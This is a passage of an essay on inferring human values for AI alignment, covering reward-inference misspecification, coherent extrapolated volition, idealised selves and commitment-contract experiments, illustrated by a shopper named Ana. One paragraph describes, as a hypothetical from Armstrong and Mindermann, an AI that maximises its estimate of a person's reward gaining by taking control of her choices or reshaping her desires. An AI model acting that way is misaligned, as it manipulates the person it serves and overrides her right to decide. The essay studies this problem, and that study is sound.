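No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model lead to only small errors in the inferred values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases can be constructed that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward function. These are worst cases, designed to fool the system. Under assumptions that Hong and Bhatia consider reasonable, the error in the reward function grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, so improving the model is worth the effort.

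Two related papers study which errors are tolerable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) looks for conditions that fully describe the errors each standard model can withstand. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines how much the inferred reward function can differ from the true one, and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

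A proportional error does little harm when one option is much better than the other, but it matters more in a close choice like Ana's. Suppose the system knows that she values spending at 7, and her record implies that giving looks worth 4.8 to her on payday. If she multiplies later benefits by 0.6, giving is really worth 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 8, more than spending. If she multiplies them by 0.7, giving is worth about 6.9, slightly less than spending. This moderate change in the estimate reverses what the assistant should do. An error that small would be a good result for economists measuring one person's present bias, and people mostly argue about their ideals when the choice is close.

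### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that to infer people's values, a system needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. The system can't learn these from observation, but a few simple ones might be enough for it to infer values from data.

People evidently manage something like this, because they constantly judge what others want and often agree. When a chess player leaves her queen undefended, people assume she wanted to win and blundered. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. But people agree mostly about easy cases. Caplan and Alexander have seen much the same evidence about heavy drinkers, yet Caplan thinks they have an unusual preference and Alexander thinks they have an affliction.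 Shared assumptions help least when someone's ideals and behaviour conflict, because people disagree about which is the mistake.

The system could ask Ana what she values, but it would still need an assumption about when she is telling the truth about herself, because her answers are part of her policy and the theorem applies to them too. This assumption is easier to accept than most, since people rely on it every day and Ana may prefer an assistant that takes her word to one that has a theory about her. But she gives different answers in January and in the shop, so the assumption must also specify which answer counts when they conflict.

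The system could instead give each model of Ana some weight. If it gave the present-biased model and the noisy one about equal weight, it might send part of the money or check with her first. This is safer than picking one model. But it still relies on the assumptions, because they determine the starting weights, and further observation won't change the relative weights of models that predict the same behaviour.

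Designers also have to decide whether the system may change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system that maximises its estimate of an irrational person's reward can gain by taking control of her choices. It might steer her into pursuing her supposed goals more efficiently, or into wanting something easier to provide. An assistant that was sure Ana valued giving could judge that making her unable to enjoy shopping would improve her life. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework cannot represent a person's right to decide for herself, so designers would have to add that.

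### Are preferences the wrong target?

A more radical response is that the whole search is for the wrong thing. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticised what they called the preferentist approach to AI alignment. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) says this approach assumes that preferences represent human values adequately, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to data about preferences will make them safe.

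Smart and colleagues then read 94 papers on value alignment to check how common such assumptions are. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a substitute. The sample probably overstates this somewhat, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI systems with human feedback, which usually takes the form of preferences.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop the criticism in two ways. They argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice, such as impulse, addiction and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her friends has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of her parents. They also argue that a ranking contains no reasons. It can record that Ana ranks giving to charity above buying coats, but not that she does so because she thinks people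 shouldn't go hungry while she has money to spare. Without the reason, a system can't work out what she would want if the charity turned out to be useless.

Economists have tried to repair preferences by removing biases or setting aside choices made in bad conditions. Edelman and colleagues reply that every repair brings in a judgement from outside the preferences, since preferences themselves don't determine what counts as full information or as a bad condition. This agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, which they reached by a different argument.

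Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would represent what a person cares about, why she cares about it and how her values support one another. In one of their examples, someone asks an AI assistant about health, and the assistant finds out that she wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. They compare such a model to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone should say. They say the work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

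For Ana, this would be an improvement in some ways. An assistant that knew her reasons could tell her that another charity would feed more people, or notice that she buys coats mainly after bad weeks at work. It could also discuss the conflict with her, which is difficult with only a ranking.

But a thick model still has to classify her wish for a coat as a value or a taste. Edelman and colleagues want models to recognise what most people would accept as legitimate values, such as love, responsibility and community, and to separate these from tastes, fads and addictions. By that standard, giving to the hungry is a value and buying another coat probably isn't, so Ana's ideal wins without anyone checking her bank record. Hanson would object that people profess the values that others admire, and that a test based on what most people recognise as legitimate will reward them for it. Experiments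 on the "true self" lend his objection some support, because people tend to see whatever they approve of in someone as that person's real self.

Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from changes caused by pressure or manipulation. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the model depend on what Ana would think after reflecting, and she hasn't reflected yet.

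## What happens when inconsistent preferences are extrapolated?

If Ana hasn't reflected yet, an AI system could try to predict where reflection would take her and act on the prediction. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal of this kind. He meant it for an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, which would follow humanity's wishes rather than one shopper's. But humanity's wishes start out as individual people's wishes, and one person's wishes can conflict with each other even before anyone tries to combine them with other people's.

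### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces the idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A a "decision" and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

He gives four reasons why handing Fred box A would not really help him. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will wish he had chosen box B, which would have satisfied him. He wanted the box with the diamond in it, and he named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Finally, he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was.

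The example is easy because all the reasons favour the same box. In Ana's case, they might conflict. The coat might make her happier that evening but leave her with regrets by the weekend. She has no single aim, like getting the diamond, that both giving and spending were meant to serve, and she already knows the main facts.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defined CEV in a sentence he called poetic, then explained each clause:

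| Clause | What the AI would try to work out |
|---|---|
| "knew more" | What people would want if they had the relevant facts, such as where the diamond is |
| "thought faster" | What they would want after more or better thinking |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | What they would want if they had changed the parts of themselves they would like to change |
| "had grown up farther together" | What they would want after more years of living with and influencing one another |
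| "converges rather than diverges" | Which results it can predict, and which depend on decisions people have yet to make |
| "cohere rather than interfere" | How far people's wishes support one another, counting strength as well as numbers |
| "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Which of their own desires people would want it to take into account |
| "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | Whether people would want it to rewrite or replace the whole procedure |

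The first two clauses are enough for Fred, but the third matters most for Ana. If she wishes she were more generous, the AI has to imagine a more generous Ana, who would give more, so the answer almost follows from the instruction.

Yudkowsky and others word this condition differently in a restatement last updated in 2023. They ask what people would want if they knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control or a better ability to change themselves. This version favours Ana's ideal less, because she could use the ability to change herself to get rid of her guilt instead of using better self-control to keep her resolution. If she knew herself perfectly, she might even realize that her January promise was only a ritual.

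### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky knew that people's wishes can conflict in ways that facts don't settle, and his second example about Fred involves such a conflict. Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years. If Fred had less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

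Few people would want the AI to help Fred kill Steve, but the reasoning differs from the box case, where nobody thinks Fred's wrong guess about the diamond deserves any weight against the truth. In the second case, the AI gets its answer by weakening Fred's hatred and keeping his principle. If it weakened the principle and kept the hatred, it would arrive at a Fred who was glad to kill Steve and embarrassed that he had ever hesitated.

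Yudkowsky weakens the hatred because Fred himself wants to hate less and doesn't want fewer principles. That is a real difference between the two attitudes, and it counts for more because Fred's wish is lasting. But this reasoning gives priority to Fred's wishes about his own character, and Frankfurt's critics wanted a justification for that priority. It also works less well for Ana if she wishes on some days that shops tempted her less and on others that she could enjoy a coat in peace.

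The clause can also strengthen a bad ideal. Huckleberry Finn wished he were firm enough to turn Jim in, so an AI that made him more the person he wished he were might make him do it. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that Huck would give up that wish if he knew more and had grown up longer with other people. If so, the other clauses are correcting the third, and the result depends on how much weight each one gets.

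### Muddle, spread and distance

Yudkowsky named the ways extrapolation can go wrong, though he thought better names would replace his. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. Spread means the AI can't predict which of several things a person would come to want. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, so the distance is short. A wish he could accept only after long education and argument is at medium distance, and one he would find incomprehensible is at long distance.

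Despite its name, CEV does not guarantee that people's wishes will turn out to be coherent. If muddle and spread are too great, a newly built AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and said that engineers should not then substitute another question just because it has an answer.

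Where wishes partly agree, he didn't want a simple majority to decide. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

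He had second thoughts about these rules before he finished the essay. He still liked them for a world that people might live in, but worried that starting an AI with them would make it too hard for people to agree on better ones. They seem sound as advice to Ana's assistant. It should hesitate to do something it thinks she may come to hate, but an equally uncertain guess that she would come to love something is a poor reason to impose it on her.

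Yudkowsky was stricter about human helpers. He thought people extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering in one another's lives, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. A human assistant who followed this rule could show Ana the charity's results, but would have to buy the coat if she still wanted it.

### Three charities

Even a person who wants to resolve her own contradictions may be able to do so in several ways. Suppose Ana has decided to give, and is choosing among a local food bank, mosquito nets and medical research. She prefers the food bank to nets because she can see its work for herself. She prefers nets to research because nets are sure to do some good, while research may fail. But she prefers research to the food bank because successful research could help far more people.

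Each judgement has a sensible reason behind it, and none has to rest on a factual mistake. Ana could become consistent by giving up any one of them. Suppose she compares two charities, then compares the winner with the third and gives to whichever wins:

| Compared first | Compared next | Ana gives to | Judgement she never uses | Her ranking without that judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (A wins) | A and C | C | B over C | C, A, B |
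| B and C (B wins) | B and A | A | C over A | A, B, C |
| C and A (C wins) | C and B | B | A over B | B, C, A |

Each starting point leads Ana to a different charity. Afterwards she has a consistent ranking and can defend every step that led to it, so she might easily believe she has discovered what she wanted all along.

Measuring how strongly Ana holds each judgement could remove the dependence on order. If she prefers A to B by 3, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1, she can drop the last judgement because it is the weakest, and A wins wherever she starts. But this requires the three strengths to be comparable, and they may not be stable. If she had just read about a medical breakthrough, her preference for C over A might be the strongest.

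In real life, nobody fixes the order in which Ana thinks about the charities. It might depend on which leaflet arrived first, and her mood when she read it might affect which arguments she came to trust. An AI that simulated her reflection many times might find a third of the simulated Anas supporting each charity. In Yudkowsky's terms, resolving her muddle would have produced spread. All the simulated Anas would still rather give to one of the three than throw the money away, so the AI could act on that shared preference and leave the choice of charity to her.

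Yudkowsky discussed the order of extrapolation when a reader suggested relying on the wisest people's wishes. He answered that a person can't ask how she would define wisdom if she were wiser, because that question already requires a definition of "wiser". She can ask how she would define it if she knew more and thought faster, let that version of herself define wisdom for the next round, and repeat this until the answer stops changing. This avoids the circularity, but such a process can reach different answers depending on where it starts, as Ana's choice of charity does.

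He also allowed the AI to try a second order of evaluation if the first produced no agreement among people, but not to search through every possible order. This limit makes sense because, with Ana's three charities, someone free to choose the order could get any result he liked and still claim to be following her wishes.

### Does reflection bring people closer together?

Stuart Armstrong, who co-authored the planner-reward theorem, argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that the coherence and extrapolation in CEV work against each other. He imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and an extreme libertarian. An observer could learn very little from their beliefs about whether they are kind or rude in everyday life, but more about how each would vote and which charities each would support. Their beliefs matter most for what each would do with complete power over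 the universe, because one person's paradise would be hell for the others.

Armstrong thinks people's ideas about who they wish they were come mainly from their visions of an ideal world. The more an AI extrapolates, the more weight these visions get and the less people agree. Yudkowsky's clause about growing up together is meant to bring people closer to agreement, but Armstrong thinks it only hides the difficulty. He suggests first finding what people agree on and only then extrapolating.

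An AI can reach different results depending on whether it extrapolates people's preferences separately or starts from what they already share. Suppose Ana and her neighbour would both feed a hungry child at the door. If the AI extrapolated their preferences separately, Ana might come to want a worldwide welfare state and her neighbour a world in which nobody depends on anyone else, which would leave the AI little agreement to act on. If it started from their shared willingness to feed the child, it might conclude that both want no child to go hungry. The second result looks better, but it leaves out whatever they disagreed about at the start, however much they cared about it.

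Armstrong describes the contrast as one between near and far mode. His argument requires only that people differ more in their plans for the universe than in their manners, which is hard to deny. It doesn't depend on distance by itself making people think more abstractly, an effect the replications found little sign of. The argument is weaker on what everyday agreement shows, because social pressure can make people behave alike without making them value the same things, as a commenter on the post observed. An AI that started from everyday conduct might therefore mostly extrapolate people's politeness rather than their values.

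Another reply, probably by Yudkowsky, defends CEV. Its writer uses "we" when describing how the extrapolation is designed and, when asked whether this had always been the plan, said it was an issue "I hadn't formulated explicitly at the time". According to the reply, the AI would work out what the fundamentalist would choose if he shared its expectations about what would happen after each action. It would not predict how he would scream back if told that God doesn't exist. The reply says such counterfactuals "mostly eliminate far mode", except where abstract ideals would affect situations people live in.

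Extrapolation would help when people's visions of an ideal society rest on false expectations. A Marxist and a libertarian who could accurately foresee daily life in each other's ideal society might disagree less. But they might still disagree about whether those societies were fair.

The reply would also answer much of Hanson's charge that CEV favours far mode, but it would somewhat weaken the case for Ana's ideal. If Ana accurately expected both the feel of the coat and the meals her money would buy, she might choose either. Her January promise would get no extra weight, whereas the clause about the people we wish we were seems to give it some. The replier admitted to being unsure how to balance people's stated decisions against their urges, and the AI can't extrapolate Ana without that balance.

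The discussion then turned to heroin addicts. One suggestion was to look for features of a desire that would justify removing it directly. The AI could ask whether an earlier version of the addict would have wanted the desire gone, and whether the addict would be glad to have lost it if almost nothing else about him changed. Both tests give sensible answers for heroin. Ana's wish for coats might fail the second test, but so might her wish to give, since without it she would keep her money and feel no guilt. The first test favours whichever Ana came earlier, but Januaries and paydays alternate, so neither Ana is clearly the earlier one.

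### One question at a time

Armstrong has also proposed extrapolating as little as possible. He starts from single judgements, in which a person has two situations in mind, *s* and *t*, and prefers one of them. He writes each judgement as a number *J*(*s*, *t*), which is positive if she prefers *s*, negative if she prefers *t*, and further from zero the stronger her preference. Swapping the situations reverses the sign, so *J*(*t*, *s*) = −*J*(*s*, *t*). At any moment a person is making very few such judgements, often none. Someone choosing a coat has no opinion in mind about the rights of Neanderthals, but would quickly form one if a friend told her that explorers had found a living tribe of them.

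Armstrong uses the term "one-step hypothetical" for a prompt about something new to the person, such as a friend's question, an email or something on television. The AI estimates how she would react to a short prompt that was the first of its kind in, say, a week. Those limits keep the AI from gradually talking her into different values. It estimates her reaction as she is, not as she would be if she were cleverer or kinder. Armstrong describes this as the first tentative step of CEV.

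A reader objected that people might answer an unfamiliar question at random, then persuade themselves that they had meant it. Armstrong replied that the self-persuasion doesn't matter, because the AI would estimate most of the answers without asking anyone, and people can't talk themselves into answers they never gave. He partly accepted the worry about randomness, since he expects the answers to contradict one another more often than answers to ordinary questions do, but he doesn't expect them to be completely random. If Ana favours the food bank under one wording and mosquito nets under another, the AI learns something from how her answer changes.

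The method would reveal Ana's circular preferences without removing them. Asked one question in each of three separate imaginary weeks, she would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The AI wouldn't have influenced her by choosing the order in which she reflected, but if it had to pick a charity, it would still need a way to combine her answers. The strengths of her preferences might help if anyone knew how to measure them, though Armstrong concedes that they are difficult to define.

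### When the signs of a preference separate

An observer can try to learn what people value from their choices, their statements, their regrets or a procedure such as CEV. Armstrong argues that these methods seem to measure the same thing only because they usually agree in ordinary life. He compares them to weather instruments in a town that has only sunny days and snowstorms, where the temperature, cloud cover, wind or air pressure alone is enough to tell the weather. The first rainy day would show that these are different things.

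A powerful AI would probably produce the equivalent of rainy days, and people would want it to. If it ended poverty, for example, life would change in a way that most people would welcome but have never experienced. Armstrong thinks it would then be a mistake to ask whether the AI should follow people's regrets or their statements, because the two would no longer be tied to each other or to some underlying value. Someone would first need a theory of what human values are.

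Stuart Armstrong made a related point about what happens to old concepts in new conditions in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The everyday idea of temperature has at least two direct descendants, the quantity that physicists define by how energy changes with entropy and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. Ana's idea of generosity could divide in a similar way. Today she can help the hungry by giving up some of her income. If nobody were hungry, one descendant of her ideal might still require her to give something up for others, while another would already be met. We can't tell from her record which one she meant, because she has never had to separate them.

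The methods already need correcting in ordinary life. Some of the Chicago White Sox were trying to lose baseball games in 1919, so an observer who assumed that players want to win would have misread them. Nobody expects complete honesty in a courtroom or a political debate, and people who buy tickets for horror films want to be afraid. Most people recognise these exceptions easily, but they can't state a rule that covers every case, and they don't always agree, as in the dispute over mental illness.

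One response is to let wiser versions of people find the missing theory. If they suspected some members of going wrong, they could quarantine them while the others checked their behaviour. Armstrong thinks this is useful but incomplete. People can already foresee that such a group might give in to social pressure, or that its strange surroundings might distort its members' values. If the group's conclusion could be wrong in these ways, it can't be what defines human values.

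### Which idealised self?

Joe Carlsmith raises the same difficulty for a single person. He begins with a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in its program. An engineer could make the robot cleverer and check that the goal hadn't changed, but nobody would need an idealised robot to learn what the real one wants, because they could read the goal. People have no written goal to check. On the theory Carlsmith is examining, something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of that person would want it. There is no separate answer to compare those wants with, so what counts as valuable depends on how the idealising is done.

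Full information is the most promising standard that doesn't depend on the person's own opinions. It would correct Fred's guess about the boxes. But a being that knew everything would be nothing like the person it came from. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines. This self says creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, but can't explain why in terms the actual Carlsmith would understand. The actual Carlsmith can't tell whether this self has seen something precious or gone wrong.

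Full information may also not settle which of two aims ranks higher, just as SuperReasoner's perfect knowledge might not settle whether cake is better than fruit. The order in which a person learns things can matter too, as it does with the charities. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether her fully informed self would have read it, and she worries because she would say yes after reading it.

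Ana may be as divided about how to reflect as she is about coats, so letting her choose the procedure may not resolve the inconsistency. It is also unclear why her opinions about reflection should overrule all her others. If they determined the procedure, nothing could correct them, even if the procedure told her to give up something she loved.

Letting Ana's idealised self choose the procedure is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Some procedures would lead her to approve of them, but that is too easy a test, since someone who brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for it. Adding more checks doesn't clearly help. If ten copies of Ana thought about the matter for a thousand years, somebody could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why nobody had checked their method.

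Carlsmith allows that the procedures might agree completely, or at least on a lot. He expects that none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either really would be a mistake for him. But he denies that any idealised self has automatic authority. A friend of his was upset that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend is free to reject that self and try to become someone else.

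Yudkowsky partly agrees with Carlsmith. He wrote that a CEV has no moral authority, and that he would not be obliged to change his opinions to match it. But he also thought it would be silly, and even harmful, for someone to argue with her own extrapolated volition, because she would be resisting a conclusion she would otherwise have reached. If Carlsmith is right, she might also have reached several different conclusions, so it can be sensible to argue with one of them.

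### Advisers without authority

On Carlsmith's view, extrapolation can still correct mistakes about how to reach a goal, as in the cases of the diamond and the glass of bleach. It can also rule out some actions. If nearly every plausible version of Ana would be horrified by an action, her assistant has a good reason not to take it, even if those versions disagree about everything else.

For the questions in between, idealised selves can act as advisers. The assistant could tell Ana what she would probably think after visiting the people the charity helps, after a year of giving every month, and after a year of buying coats without guilt. She could then decide how far to trust each of these imagined selves, and could reasonably trust them less the more they differ from who she is now. Carlsmith readily trusts an imagined ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and see everything but isn't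 much cleverer than he is. He trusts it less as it makes copies of itself and builds a civilisation he can't understand.

How much a person should defer to her idealised self also depends on how settled her views already are. Someone who has no idea which charity to support has little to lose by deferring, but someone with a firm conviction might give up something she thinks worth fighting for in exchange for the result of a procedure that could easily have gone another way.

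A powerful AI might have to act before people have chosen their advisers, so its designers would have to decide which idealised selves it should listen to. They could limit the damage by having it act only where many different procedures agree and keep other options open, as Yudkowsky wanted. That would still be their decision, and he acknowledged that programmers are making a choice even when they hand the choice to humanity.

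Carlsmith leaves the decision to the person as she actually is. For Ana this brings back the original problem, because in January she would probably trust the version of herself who had given for a year, and on payday she would probably trust the version who had enjoyed her coats.

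## Should the target be what people would choose if they could bind themselves?

When asked which imagined self she trusts, Ana gives one answer in January and another on payday. One proposal instead defines a person's values as whatever she would bind herself to in a strong-commitment world, a hypothetical world where people can easily and fully bind their later choices. Suppose Ana could say one word in January and a tenth of every later salary would go to charity, however she felt on payday. If she would say it, giving is among her values under this proposal, despite her bank record. Otherwise, her January statement mostly didn't reflect what she values.

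Saying the word takes no effort, but it commits Ana to parting with the money. Someone who merely enjoys sounding generous can profess an ideal every year and keep her salary, but in a strong-commitment world she would have to give up one or the other. The proposal also ignores obstacles such as paperwork, forgetfulness and the shop on Ana's way home, all of which affect her bank record. It can also give an answer between her ideal and her behaviour. If she would bind herself to give 3% but not 10%, 3% is probably a better estimate of what she wants than the 10% she promises or the roughly 1% she gives on average.

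Choosing to bind yourself is different from choosing to bind everyone. Ana might vote for a tax that made the whole country give, but never commit only her own money. A nun may take a vow of poverty without wanting to impose it on her neighbours. Most of the evidence is about people who bind only themselves.

### Hanson's warning

Hanson thinks people's behaviour shows that they don't want their ideals to rule them. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Commitment* starts from an experiment on plans that people felt they should support but didn't much want, such as exercising. People supported these plans more when the start was two years away than when it was as soon as possible. He says preachers and policymakers talk as if far-mode ideals should govern decisions. If people agreed, they could sign contracts that forced them to live up to those ideals, but they are reluctant to do this even to lose weight.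 He infers that people talk as if they want far mode to have more control, but act to give near mode more control.

In Hanson's account, foragers had only weak ways of holding one another to promises, so they could talk idealistically with little consequence. Farming societies were better at enforcing promises, but only a limited range of standard ones. He regards the resulting hypocrisy as a delicate compromise and warns against crude attempts to let one side win.

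The replications give little reason to believe that distance puts people in a separate mode of thought, but the argument about contracts doesn't depend on that claim. If Ana keeps saying that she wants to give and keeps declining an easy way to make herself do it, her refusal needs an explanation. Hanson's other evidence is weaker. He points out that legal systems forbid many sorts of contract, but the absence of a forbidden contract shows little about who would have signed it. He also mentions positive interest rates, at which people trade more money tomorrow for less today, but borrowers may expect to be richer tomorrow or have a good use for the money now.

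His extreme case is Yudkowsky's plan for a powerful AI, which Hanson described as a hope of giving the machine an unchangeable summary of humanity's best ideals. Michael Vassar objected to this description. Hanson then conceded that CEV might escape his criticism by definition, because an AI that did what people would choose if they knew more and thought faster would not make the mistake of giving ideals too much weight. But nobody can build a machine from that definition alone. Hanson replied that its designers would have to add a great deal of detail, which would affect the result, and he feared they would settle it in far mode.

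The planner-reward theorem supports the first part of this reply, since it shows that designers can't get a definition of a mistake from behaviour alone. The fear about far mode is harder to support. Researchers who infer values from what people do are already giving everyday choices a lot of weight. There is a plainer reason to worry about the designers, which is that they may not have to live with the ideals they build in. And Ana could cancel a standing order if she hated it, whereas people might have no way to overrule a machine that ran the world. (Yudkowsky did want people's extrapolated wishes to be able to rewrite the procedure, so "unchangeable" is not quite fair to him.)

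### Who signs?

Economists have tested whether people avoid commitment by offering it to them. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines that offered some customers a savings account they could not withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest in return for this restriction. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Giné, Karlan and Zinman, staff from the same bank approached smokers in the street. Smokers who signed up paid their own money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. If they failed, the money went to charity.

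In another Philippine experiment, John (*When Commitment Fails*) let customers choose a savings plan with regular instalments and set their own penalty for missing them. Schilbach (2019, *Alcohol and Self-Control*) offered cycle-rickshaw drivers in India a choice between payments that depended on their being sober and unconditional payments.

| What people could sign | Share who accepted | What happened |
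|---|---|---|
| Savings locked until a chosen date or amount (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% of 710 | After a year, the offer had raised average savings by 411 pesos (US$8), about 80% of what customers had held before |
| Own money lost after a failed nicotine test (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | The offer made smokers 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test at 12 months |
| Savings instalments with a self-chosen penalty (John) | 27% | Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of those who signed defaulted and lost money |
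| Payments for sobriety (Schilbach) | Most of 229, at a substantial cost | Drivers who received the incentives at random drank less in the daytime and saved 50% more |

Hanson is right that most people turn such contracts down, at least in the Philippines. But many accepted restrictions that only someone who wanted self-control would have reason to want. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails*, 42% of the customers in John's experiment who were offered restrictions on their withdrawals accepted them. The 11% of smokers who signed is also more substantial than it looks, since only 17% of American smokers in a 2001 survey had used nicotine patches, gum or similar aids in the past year.

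The evidence for some of these effects is weak. The average increase in the savings experiment was significant only at the 90% level, and half of the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, or about $2. Automatic transfers into the account are the closest thing in these experiments to Ana's standing order, but only two of the 202 customers who signed chose them. Many said they didn't use their main account regularly enough for transfers to make sense.

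There is better evidence that signing is related to self-control. Ashraf and colleagues had asked customers beforehand about hypothetical sums of money. Women who were impatient about a delay starting now, but patient about the same delay starting in six months, were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. The difference among men was small and not significant. *Working over Time*, by Ned Augenblick and colleagues (2015), studied when people chose to do tedious work and when they chose to receive money. Participants showed much more present bias about work than about money, and those with more bias about work were also keener on a contract binding them to their earlier plans.

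Forty-seven percent of the Philippine savers were putting money aside for a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or a local fiesta, and others were saving for school fees or a house. The rickshaw drivers' total drinking did not change, so those who gave up alcohol during the day presumably drank more at night. People in these experiments were binding themselves to ordinary plans that temptation kept disrupting, and hardly anyone was committing to help strangers. The results show that people sometimes want to be held to their longer-term wishes, but not that they want to be held to their noblest ones.

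### Reasons for refusing

A refusal might mean that Ana prefers the coat, but it could also mean that she doesn't expect to be tempted. If she believes every January that she will give this year, she has no reason to sign a contract. That belief must get harder to hold after each failure, but people do seem to misjudge themselves in this way. Of the smokers who put their own money at risk, 66% failed to quit. Giné and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may be one reason, but that some of these smokers may have known their odds and wanted to make an honest attempt. Those who failed had also deposited less than those who quit.

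John's results suggest that people who were partly aware of their weakness signed up with penalties too small to stop them from giving in, while people who were fully aware were warier of signing but better at choosing a penalty that worked. If so, some of those who know themselves best refuse the contracts on offer because the contracts are weak. They might well sign if strong commitments were available, so actual sign-up rates could understate how many people would choose to bind themselves then.

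Refusing can also make sense for someone who sees her temptations clearly, because a contract takes away flexibility. In the present-bias example, Ana gained 0.6 by binding herself a month ahead. Suppose that in an emergency, such as a broken boiler, keeping the money would be worth 20 to her instead of 7, while giving it away would still be worth 8. Seen from a month ahead, when she counts every benefit at 0.6 of its value, she would lose 0.6 × (20 − 8) = 7.2 by signing, as much as she gains in twelve ordinary months. If she expects one emergency a year, she does slightly better not to sign, even though in each of the other eleven months she would rather give the money away. An assistant that took her refusal as proof that she prefers coats would be mistaken.

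Ana could ask for exceptions. The Philippine bank let savers withdraw early, with documents, for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and after six months nobody had used these exceptions. But Ana can list only the emergencies she foresees. If the contract allows for others, somebody has to decide on the day whether a broken boiler counts, and on payday she may be quick to treat an expense as an emergency.

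### Reasons for signing

Signing a commitment contract is also ambiguous evidence of what someone wants. Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) offered members of an American gym contracts to exercise more often. Many signed and did exercise more, but about half of those who signed also accepted a contract to exercise less often. It is hard to think of a settled wish that would explain both choices. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of their own inconsistency, whereas one would expect it to rise if signers mainly wanted protection from a weakness they knew about. FORRT's replication database entry *Who Chooses Commitment?* records that a 2024 reproduction confirmed the main results computationally. An error in the analysis is therefore unlikely, though a different gym might still give different results.

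An assistant could try the same check on Ana by offering her a second form that would bind her to spend the tenth on herself. If she signed that too, her signature on the first form would mean very little.

Some people may have signed because of social pressure. Marketers visited the Philippine savers at home or at work, and a bank employee visited most of the smokers every week to collect deposits. Hanson would add that signing makes a good impression. However, similar visits that encouraged people to save without offering the new account had no clear effect on their balances. The effect on smoking also lasted for six months after the contract ended, when nobody had money at stake. Both results count against social pressure as the whole explanation. Karlan was president of stickK when the smoking study came out, and Zinman advised the company on research, so independent studies are useful.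 *Put a Bet on It* (Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues, 2023) reports one with 1,629 members of a Stockholm gym. Offering them a contract with their own money at stake increased their visits and made them more likely to reach their goals.

A saver may also want a locked account to restrain other people, since it gives her a good excuse when relatives ask for money. Ashraf and colleagues considered whether wives were hiding savings from their husbands, but single women were at least as likely as married women to sign up. Single women there mostly live with their extended families, so they might have been hiding savings from parents or uncles.

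People may bind themselves for reasons other than fear of giving in. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often took the chance to rule out an easy option before choosing a larger reward that required effort or waiting. Their pattern of choices fitted a wish to increase their motivation better than a wish to guard against weak will. Ana might find giving more pleasant if she had already ruled out the coat.

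So Ana's signature is no more direct a measure of her values than her spending is. It is still better evidence than a January promise if she signs in private, declines the opposite contract, and knows how she has behaved in the past.

### The warm boy and the cold boy

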